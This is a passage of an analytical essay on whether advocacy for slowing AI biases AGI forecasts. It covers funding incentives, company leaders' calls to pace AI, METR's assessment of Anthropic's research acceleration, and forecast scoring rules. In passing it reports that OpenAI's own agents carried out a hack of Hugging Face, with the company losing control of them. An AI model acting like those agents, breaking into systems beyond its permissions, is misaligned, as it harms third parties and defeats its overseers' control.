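Sevilla pointed out that AI 2027 relied heavily on Epoch's work, even though he disagreed with the scenario's perspective. Much of the data behind it therefore came from an organisation whose director opposed slowing AI and some of whose staff left to speed it up. A critic has less reason to suspect bias in this data than if campaigners had gathered it all themselves, since they might have collected whatever made AGI look near.

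When the founders' essay on the book appeared on a forum, one reader accused them of motivated reasoning, since an AI company profits if people dismiss the risks. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and which would lose its donors if the two announced that the risk was low. The second reader thought MIRI's incentive might be even stronger, because engineers at Mechanize could move to safety work, while few other employers would want MIRI's kind of expertise.

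A third reader answered that these salaries are ordinary in AI. A researcher who prepares for AI dangers at OpenAI has a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares. Soares used to be an engineer at Google and Microsoft. By contrast, Barnett will probably be a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds. The reader also thought that donors who shared Yudkowsky's general outlook would probably keep giving if he moved to a less alarming problem.

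Yudkowsky replied that he had once received a large gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's public mission twice, once in 2001, when he decided that AI might be dangerous, and again in the early 2020s, when he concluded that technical safety work would not finish in time. Barnett called the idea that money drives Yudkowsky's views very weak. He admitted that the charge was more plausible against himself, because he stood to gain far more. But he had argued against AI risk and against a pause in hundreds of comments and conversations since at least 2023, before he thought of starting a company. He said he could have kept quiet if he only wanted to get rich.

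Another participant objected that this defence answers a charge of lying, not one of motivated reasoning, and that people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves. The objection is fair, but the dates of Barnett's comments show that Mechanize's money can't have caused his original opinion, though it could make him slower to abandon it. The same goes for Yudkowsky, who became worried about AI long before anyone paid him $600,000. Barnett thinks that friends and colleagues influence such views far more than money does, which would be a problem for both sides.

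The argument was about risk, and the incentives look different for dates. A company that sells tools for automating work gains if investors expect automation soon, so the fundraising motive, which Jessica Taylor thought the strongest in 2019, should have pushed Erdil and Besiroglu towards early dates. They forecast late ones, which is some evidence that they believed their forecast. A late date could still have helped them answer people who called their company reckless.

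The founders also show that expecting powerful AI is not enough to make people campaign for a slowdown. They agree with the campaigners that AI could automate nearly all work within their lifetimes, but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

### The price of early dates that fail

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a big step towards AGI. It scored well on benchmarks, but technical bugs and the sudden withdrawal of older models overshadowed the release. White House officials took the disappointment as evidence against the people who had warned about AI. David Sacks, then responsible for AI policy, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

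These quotations come from *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews that MIT Technology Review published in late 2025. The interviewer spoke to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Most said that their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, said, "Thank God we have more time." But they feared that officials would use one disappointing release to justify undoing progress on regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's new safety law. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

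The officials were at least premature, because the best-known early forecast was for 2027 and nobody could disprove it in 2025. The campaigners were losing credibility before any of the forecast dates had passed, because a weak product had made the forecasts look foolish. Giving an early date is therefore risky even if it turns out to be right, since people judge the forecast by each new model released before then.

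Several of those interviewed said that early dates had never been essential to their case. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter, said it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI might take 30 years. This was convenient to say when the early dates looked weak, but the letter Russell signed contains no date, which supports his account. The defence is weaker for people who put a year in a title or told a journalist that the danger was two years away.

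Later events have undermined the officials' verdict. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that the White House hosted the leaders of the major technology companies in the autumn of 2026, and that they signed an AI safety accord it called "morally binding". The accord encourages the companies to agree on safety standards, whereas officials had earlier called the warnings a distraction, but it doesn't show that officials now expect AGI soon. In November the military news site Defense One reported that, according to experts, superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, attributes the change to AI that speeds up research and could create a runaway loop. Williams doubts that progress will be as fast as the AI safety community expects, but wrote that month that its members shouldn't be dismissed as charlatans, since they include AI pioneers and people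 with impressive forecasting records.

The claim that the early forecasts had been "proven wrong" was mistaken, but they have not been proven right either. At the end of November 2026, there was still no general agreement that AGI, in the sense used here, had arrived. The campaigners' credibility could suffer more if 2027 ends without AGI. In 2025 they could answer that their dates had not come yet. People who named 2027 will no longer be able to say that, and officials who already distrust them will have a better case than they did after GPT-5.

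Forecasters can reduce this harm by publishing probabilities. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 also gives a 70% chance that it won't, and can point to that forecast if it doesn't. This works only if people remember the probability, and the experience of AI 2027 suggests that they remember the year instead.

### How much a few exceptions can prove

The bias claim is about an average tendency, so individual exceptions are only weak evidence against it. Suppose this time that the invented forecasters from earlier, whose medians follow a normal distribution around 2040 with a standard deviation of 8 years, join the campaign regardless of their dates, and that campaigning then moves each campaigner's date two years earlier. About 40% of the campaigners would still expect AGI after 2040, compared with 50% if campaigning had no effect. Meeting a random campaigner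 who expects AGI after 2040 therefore multiplies the odds of bias by 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Someone who thought bias was 50% likely should lower that to 44%.

Three independent exceptions in a row would bring this down to 34%. But people cite Marcus because he is an exception, so he is not a random example. Anyone who searches many campaigners for a late date will find one whether or not campaigning biases forecasts, so an example found that way barely changes the odds. The same applies when a critic picks Tegmark because his date is early.

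A single exception is enough to refute a stronger claim that allows none. Marcus disproves the idea that only people who expect AGI soon would want to restrain AI, and Erdil and Besiroglu disprove the idea that everyone who studies AI trends closely comes to expect AGI soon.

Measuring an average tendency would require a random sample. Telling 40% from 50% reliably would take nearly 400 campaigners and as many similar people outside the campaign, all answering the same question. The 2023 letter had more than a thousand signatories within days, so there are enough people to ask. Researchers could also ask signatories when they had expected AGI before they signed, but dated posts or emails would be better evidence because memories of old forecasts are unreliable.

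## Company leaders who ask for a slower pace

In early 2025 the heads of the leading AI companies expected AGI soon and were racing to build it. By the autumn of 2026 several still expected it soon but wanted the industry to slow down. They have seen models that outsiders haven't, and they make money when people believe in AI. Their reasons for giving early dates are therefore harder to identify than an ordinary campaigner's.

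### The staff letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It is a single sentence, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The employees asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for slowing AI if that becomes necessary, so people could sign without wanting a slowdown yet.

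Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its own agents were behind the hack of Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

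On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to an Associated Press report on KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His main concern was that AI was increasingly building its own successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

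The leaders' forecasts are mostly too vague to score. In January, Amodei wrote that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He meant a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", or millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, which goes well beyond AGI. "About to" could mean one year or five. OpenAI has given a specific date, March 2028, but for an AI system that can do AI research, not for AGI.

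### The charge of marketing

Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay reads like a threat assessment but also like "a positioning statement". That suspicion is understandable, because warning that your product will soon outthink Nobel laureates also advertises it. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it asked for a slower pace. Some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Its revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, so that valuation was about 32 times its annual revenue at that rate. Few investors would value it so highly unless they expected AI to become far more useful soon.

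A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead, since a limit on the most capable models would hold back rivals trying to overtake them. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter that summer defending the practice of building on one another's technology. Amodei instead called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. A crackdown would help Anthropic commercially whether or not it improved safety. Amodei gave other reasons for it, including cyberattacks, biological attacks and the danger of authoritarian governments getting ahead, and said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on models that anyone can download.

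Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed for investors, mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to look as normal as possible. If warnings of catastrophe helped to sell shares, the prospectus would have been the obvious place for them.

Rapid progress, on the other hand, is central to the prospectus. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors want to hear that powerful AI is close, but they have no obvious reason to want to hear that it might kill people. A marketing motive therefore explains the early dates better than it explains the warnings of danger.

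The leaders' defenders point to sacrifices that a marketing campaign would avoid. OpenAI's pause in training gave rivals time to catch up. But the company had just lost control of its own agents and needed to find out why, so it might have paused even if nobody there cared about the pace of AI. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but according to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes clear that it won't slow down alone.

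This refusal does not show that Amodei is insincere. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. A leader could sincerely ask for a joint slowdown and keep racing until he gets one. An insincere leader could do the same, because the request doesn't require him to slow down until every competitor agrees.

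The support of so many employees makes a publicity stunt less likely, though employees often own shares in their companies and so may also benefit from the publicity. Support from scientists with less to gain is better evidence. Two such scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed the 2023 letter more than three years before Amodei's essay.

Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, which is about 17 years of sales at its April-to-June rate. A company that thought powerful AI was decades away would be reckless to sign such contracts. The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic believes its own forecasts of rapid growth, but they also give it a strong reason to keep other people believing them.

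### What Anthropic reported and what METR found

The leaders' main argument for slowing down is that AI already speeds up AI research, which outsiders have now partly checked. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

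Anthropic estimated the speed-up at less than twofold in its public risk report of August. It gave figures of 1.5 or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which documents the model's abilities and risks, and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models.

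METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It saw scores for unreleased models, training records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

METR's main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the index before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

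That confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. With an allowance for the jump, he gets 1.4. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left in. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

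METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another caveat from METR, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later increase look larger.

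Anthropic supplied the data and could remove anything confidential from the public version. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

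METR chose its own methods and wrote its own conclusions. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. It has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company's February risk report that the risk was very low, but judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

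In November METR again disagreed with Anthropic, this time concluding that the company's public figure was too low and that its August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic had written in a private version of the report that the acceleration might already exceed a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

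This counts somewhat against the marketing charge, because a company that wanted to advertise its speed could have said "about two" and had the numbers to support it. But Anthropic also had a reason to stay below two, because its policy calls for much stronger security and monitoring by the time it reaches that level. Its commercial interests therefore don't always favour the faster figure. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and 80,000 Hours reports that it stated in a later filing that it had met it.

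Some evidence does not depend on Anthropic. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but was convinced by it. However, Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own past ones. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own progress, which also suggests that the industry as a whole has not doubled its speed, though OpenAI has its own interests.

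### What each figure measures

These numbers measure different things, though people quote them as rival estimates of one thing. The table includes the data on real work that Ramez Naam used to criticize METR's chart.

| Figure | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of work | How much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under supervision | 26% in August 2026 |
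| Polls of Anthropic staff | How much faster employees feel they work with the best internal model | About 12 times |
| METR's comparison | How fast benchmark scores rise compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| Naam's estimates | Length of real tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time | 16 minutes at OpenAI, 9 at Google |

The polls were informal votes on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. Even if every employee had answered accurately, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity would not make the company's models improve twelve times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and many experiments fail.

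Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to connect the two figures. Suppose that a share c of the old progress came from growing computation and the rest from better software. If computation keeps growing at the old rate and overall progress doubles, software must improve faster by a factor of

(2 − c) / (1 − c)

This factor is 2.5 if c is a third and 3 if c is a half. Software research needs both people and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation available for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for more uncertainty and gets 4 to 9, then raises this to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last. That is close to the staff's own estimate of 12.

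The match assumes that faster work can make up for scarce experiments. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has examined the stricter case in which research needs a fixed amount of other work for every piece of code. If that other work took up half of the original working time and AI can't speed it up, even instant coding would at most double the output. A twelvefold gain in coding would then raise output by much less than Cotra's calculation suggests. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which case is closer to the truth without the evidence that the company removed.

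Naam's criticism is about how well AI does real work today, while METR's finding is about how fast AI is improving, so both could be right. He found gaps between benchmark projections and real work of 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, each a little over five doublings. If AI is improving as fast at real work as on benchmarks, its performance on real work trails by about a year and a half with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about three years with a doubling time of seven months. In that case, someone who accepted all of Naam's numbers could still expect AGI in the early 2030s.

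If models' performance on real work improves more slowly than their benchmark scores, the delay is longer and keeps growing. METR accepts that its index covers easily verified tasks and that it might overstate the real improvement. The missing evidence is a month-by-month record of how models did on the same kinds of real task, and AI companies are the ones that could publish it.

Anthropic's 26% is also consistent with Naam's figure, because Claude can lead a piece of work while a person watches and corrects it, whereas Naam's figure requires success four times out of five. He also used data from different companies.

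### Earlier predictions by company leaders

A few of the leaders' dated predictions have now come due. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In May 2026, eight months after the first deadline of September 2025, Claude was writing just over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own products and systems, by the company's count. The share worldwide was presumably lower. In June, Amodei claimed only that AI was writing "most of the code" at major AI companies, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

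His forecast was more than eight months too early, even for his own company. But he was right about the direction, and a forecast that AI would write 10% of Anthropic's code in 2026 would have been much further off.

OpenAI did better with a target Altman announced in October 2025, to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September the company said it had built one, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But OpenAI both set the target and judged whether it had met it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

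A third forecast was too low. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year. According to the prospectus, revenue from April to June was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, or almost fifteen times as much. This was a business plan rather than a public prediction, and a company that has to pay for unfilled data centres has good reason to plan cautiously. One case can't show that Amodei is cautious in private and bold in public, but comparing many plans with the public statements made at the same time could show whether he is.

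These examples are consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic about the near term. They can't show whether the leaders' dates for AGI are too early, because the last of the dates the leaders gave in January 2025 is still more than three years away.

### Why their dates cannot isolate advocacy

The leaders were predicting early dates for AGI well before they asked for a slowdown, about twenty months before in Amodei's case. Wanting a slower pace could have made him more attached to an early date, but it can't be why he first gave one.

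But Amodei has several other reasons to give an early forecast. Investors pay more for a company if they think powerful AI is close. He also sees models before anyone outside does. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, two months before his essay, and another in August or September. Those models are now part of the evidence for acceleration, because someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump. And if he wants governments to act, an early date makes his request more urgent. Any one of these influences would make an early forecast likely, so the forecast can't show which of them is at work.

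METR's visit comes closer to isolating the effect of inside information. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that before seeing Anthropic's data, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR was not selling shares, and its view changed within three months. Its staff do work on the dangers of AI, and Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive. Even so, the change shows that a company's inside information can lead people with no financial interest to expect earlier dates.

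The published findings also changed the views of people who saw only part of the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. The surprise at the findings puzzled Mowshowitz, since people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. He suspects that outsiders discounted these warnings too heavily.

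Records that could reveal the leaders' motives probably exist. Anthropic showed METR its internal forecasts of how a future model would perform. If the timelines in those forecasts were as short as those in its public statements, it would be hard to argue that the company exaggerates. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could make such records public.

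## Separating advocacy from prediction

Outsiders rarely see private forecasts like the ones Anthropic showed METR, so they have to judge a campaigner's AGI forecast by what the campaigner publishes. Forecasters can publish in ways that make it harder for advocacy to influence their forecasts, and readers can adjust for any remaining influence.

### Publishing the whole distribution

A campaigner who publishes a whole probability distribution can't report only its most alarming year. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters each gave three dates for the arrival of the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

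| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians differ by just over two years, but the dates in the last column differ by forty. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070, which can't be inferred from his median. Forecasters should also give the mode, since a scenario's title may come from it. When Scott Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, he suggested reading it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

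A wide distribution protects a forecaster's credibility when the best-known year passes without AGI. It also makes the forecast hard to refute, because almost any outcome falls inside a forty-year interval. Scoring forecasts by the probability they gave to the actual outcome helps with this. Suppose a confident forecaster spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over 2027 to 2036 and a cautious one spreads it evenly over 2027 to 2066. If AGI arrives in 2031, the confident forecaster gave that year 10% and the cautious one gave it 2.5%. If it arrives in 2045, the cautious forecaster still gave that year 2.5%, but the confident one gave it 0%.

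The distribution has to be wide on the early side too. In August, Lifland and Halstead both allowed for unknown problems with their model by moving their dates later. For example, Halstead cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. The AI Futures Project took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, so the surprise was on the early side, where they had left the least room.

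### Fixing the rules before the evidence arrives

Forecasters choose definitions, inputs and weights, and someone who chooses them after seeing where they lead can steer the result without noticing. The August update contains a simple model that shows how much room there is. It extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it:

months to wait = D × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

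U is today's uplift, T is the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and D is the number of months it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo used 2 for U, 20 for T and 5 for D. These values give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

There is some evidence for other values of U. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If U is 1.04, the wait is 44 months and the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, and the staff surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after adjusting for one unusually strong model. Those two figures put the date in about May 2027. A motivated forecaster could therefore move the date by three years using only sourced numbers.

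The three forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but admit they may have been biased without knowing it. Lifland had already seen what the simple model predicted when he set his inputs for uplift. Publishing dated inputs before running the model would be safer.

Forecasters also need to set their grading rules in advance. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress had run at 58% to 66% of the pace in the pair's own scenario when they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 58% of the scenario's pace, its superhuman coder would arrive in the summer of 2028, and at 84% in the summer of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which made their scenario look worse, so self-interest is an unlikely explanation for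 their choice. Even so, readers would not have had to wonder about their motives if they had announced a method when they published the scenario in April 2025.

Fixed rules work badly when nobody planned for the new evidence. After METR's report, the group took its old model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the new evidence. The filtered model gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. A strict update rule would have committed the group to that date, only three months away, based on a model that had just failed a test. The forecasters instead compared the filtered model's median with simpler extrapolations, which ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028, and concluded that this AI would probably arrive in 2027. That was reasonable, but a forecaster's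 motives can also influence this kind of judgement.

### Scoring rules and the ten-year wait

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) defines a strictly proper rule as one under which forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes p and reports r expects a score of

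p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. A campaigner who believes there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.25 if she reports 50%. Because the penalty is the square of the gap between what she believes and what she reports, small exaggerations add little to her expected score. Reporting 25% would add only 0.0025.

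The guarantee of honesty assumes that forecasters care only about the score. Suppose the campaigner must pay $1,000 times her Brier score, but the attention from announcing 100% is worth $300 more to her than the attention from announcing 0%, with the value rising evenly in between. (The dollar amounts are invented.) Her best report is then 15 percentage points above her belief, or 35%. If the question takes ten years to resolve and she discounts future money at 5% a year, the $1,000 is worth only $614 to her now, while the attention comes immediately and keeps its full value, so her best report rises to 44%.

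If a platform handles time badly, its scoring can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers a question with a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise resolving "no" after a year. Suppose the site averages each person's daily scores over the time the question was open. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only about 4% of it if it doesn't. To maximize their expected score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% should therefore report about 74% in those two weeks. The paper finds that many questions have this structure. "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" has it too, because it can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Some high early probabilities could therefore come from forecasters who are trying to maximize their scores.

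Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for distant questions, avoids the wait by scoring forecasters against one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different methods. Those who used reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those working under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment did not quite test reciprocal scoring itself, and that it remains unclear how well the method works elsewhere. The method also depends on who the other forecasters are, so on a panel full of campaigners it would reward people for predicting what campaigners say.

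In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for extreme long-run risks because feedback is so slow. They propose also testing forecasters in other ways, such as asking them to predict which explanations their peers will find insightful. A campaigner who does well on these tests at least understands people who disagree with her.

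Bets also penalise exaggeration by putting the forecaster's own money at risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *AI 2027*, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. The reader accepted that this wouldn't work for people certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after AGI, since their winnings would be useless to them. Such people can ask for the money in advance, as Yudkowsky did with Bryan Caplan, but a bank may lend to them on better terms. The reader replied that they should take the bank loans first and then the bet as well, for as long as each still looks worthwhile.

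The other difficulty is agreeing on definitions. A reader commenting on an Astral Codex Ten post wanted to bet against someone who gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, but first he wanted to settle what "knowledge work" means and whether jobs that don't exist yet would count. Someone who keeps failing to agree on terms may be avoiding a bet they expect to lose, or may have noticed that the terms are vague.

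Scoring a single forecast, or having the forecaster bet on it, doesn't reveal motivated reasoning, because the forecaster believes the number. Over dozens of questions, though, motivated reasoning should produce errors consistently in the same direction.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

A campaigner's warning can prevent the event she predicts. Suppose she gives a slowdown a 30% chance, and gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance if there is a slowdown and a 40% chance if there isn't. Her overall probability is

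0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31

Then her campaign goes well, and the chance of a slowdown rises to 80%. The overall probability of AGI by 2030 falls to 16%, although she has learned nothing new about AI and still puts the probability without a slowdown at 40%. If governments do slow AI and 2030 passes without AGI, critics will probably call her forecast a false alarm. But that outcome would test only her 10% estimate for AGI under a slowdown, and nobody would find out whether the 40% was right.

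Forecasters can deal with this by stating whether their forecasts allow for slowdowns. In August the AI Futures Project decided that all its forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group had been unclear about this before. The group's supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Anyone who scores the older medians therefore has to guess whether they allowed for slowdowns. In the invented example, the two readings differ by nine percentage points.

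A forecaster can also use a condition to excuse a failed forecast. Progress is never quite as fast as is technically feasible, and OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face hack already broke that condition, taken literally. The group's November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is better because it ignores short pauses, but people can still argue about what is "substantial". A forecaster could settle this beforehand by listing what would count as a substantial slowdown, such as a law capping training computation or a six-month pause at the leading company.

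Conditional forecasts are harder to score than to state. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a set-up in which the forecaster gives a separate prediction for each action a decision-maker might take, and is scored on the action taken and what followed. In the simplest version, predictions for the other actions are never scored, which an advocate could exploit. For example, a campaigner who believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 without a slowdown might announce 70%. This worsens her expected Brier score by 0.09, but only if no slowdown happens. With a 30% chance of a slowdown, her average penalty is 0.063. If the exaggeration frightens governments enough to raise that chance to 80%, the penalty falls to 0.018. Because the penalty shrinks as the exaggeration becomes more effective, scoring gives the least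 protection against exaggeration in the forecast that matters most to a campaign for a slowdown.

### Recommendations and disclosure

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and one paragraph later called for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. The call to pause begins with "If", which keeps it logically separate from the forecast. But putting the two so close together gives readers a reason to judge the forecast by whether they want a pause. The group's earlier plan for a slowdown at least came out as a separate document, which the AI Futures Project introduced as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

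Putting forecasts and recommendations in separate documents doesn't help much if the same people write both. Kokotajlo oversees both research and policy recommendations, according to the team page on the site where he and Lifland published their scenario. A nonprofit of this size can't easily split in two, but it could publish each forecast some weeks before any recommendation that relies on it. People who expect a crisis within months will be unwilling to accept that delay.

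Forecasters can more easily disclose which policies they support, who pays them, and whether they would still want a slowdown if AGI were twenty years away. Those who would still want one have less need for an early date to support their case. Helen Toner suggested that her own concern would persist even with AGI that far off.

Some scientists avoid advocacy because they think they will lose the public's trust if they take a side. John Kotcher and colleagues tested that belief in a 2014 experiment, published in 2017. They showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, which ranged from a discussion of recent evidence to a demand for a specific policy. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six versions did no harm to his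 credibility or that of his colleagues. His credibility held even when he argued for cutting carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, and fell only when he argued for more nuclear power plants.

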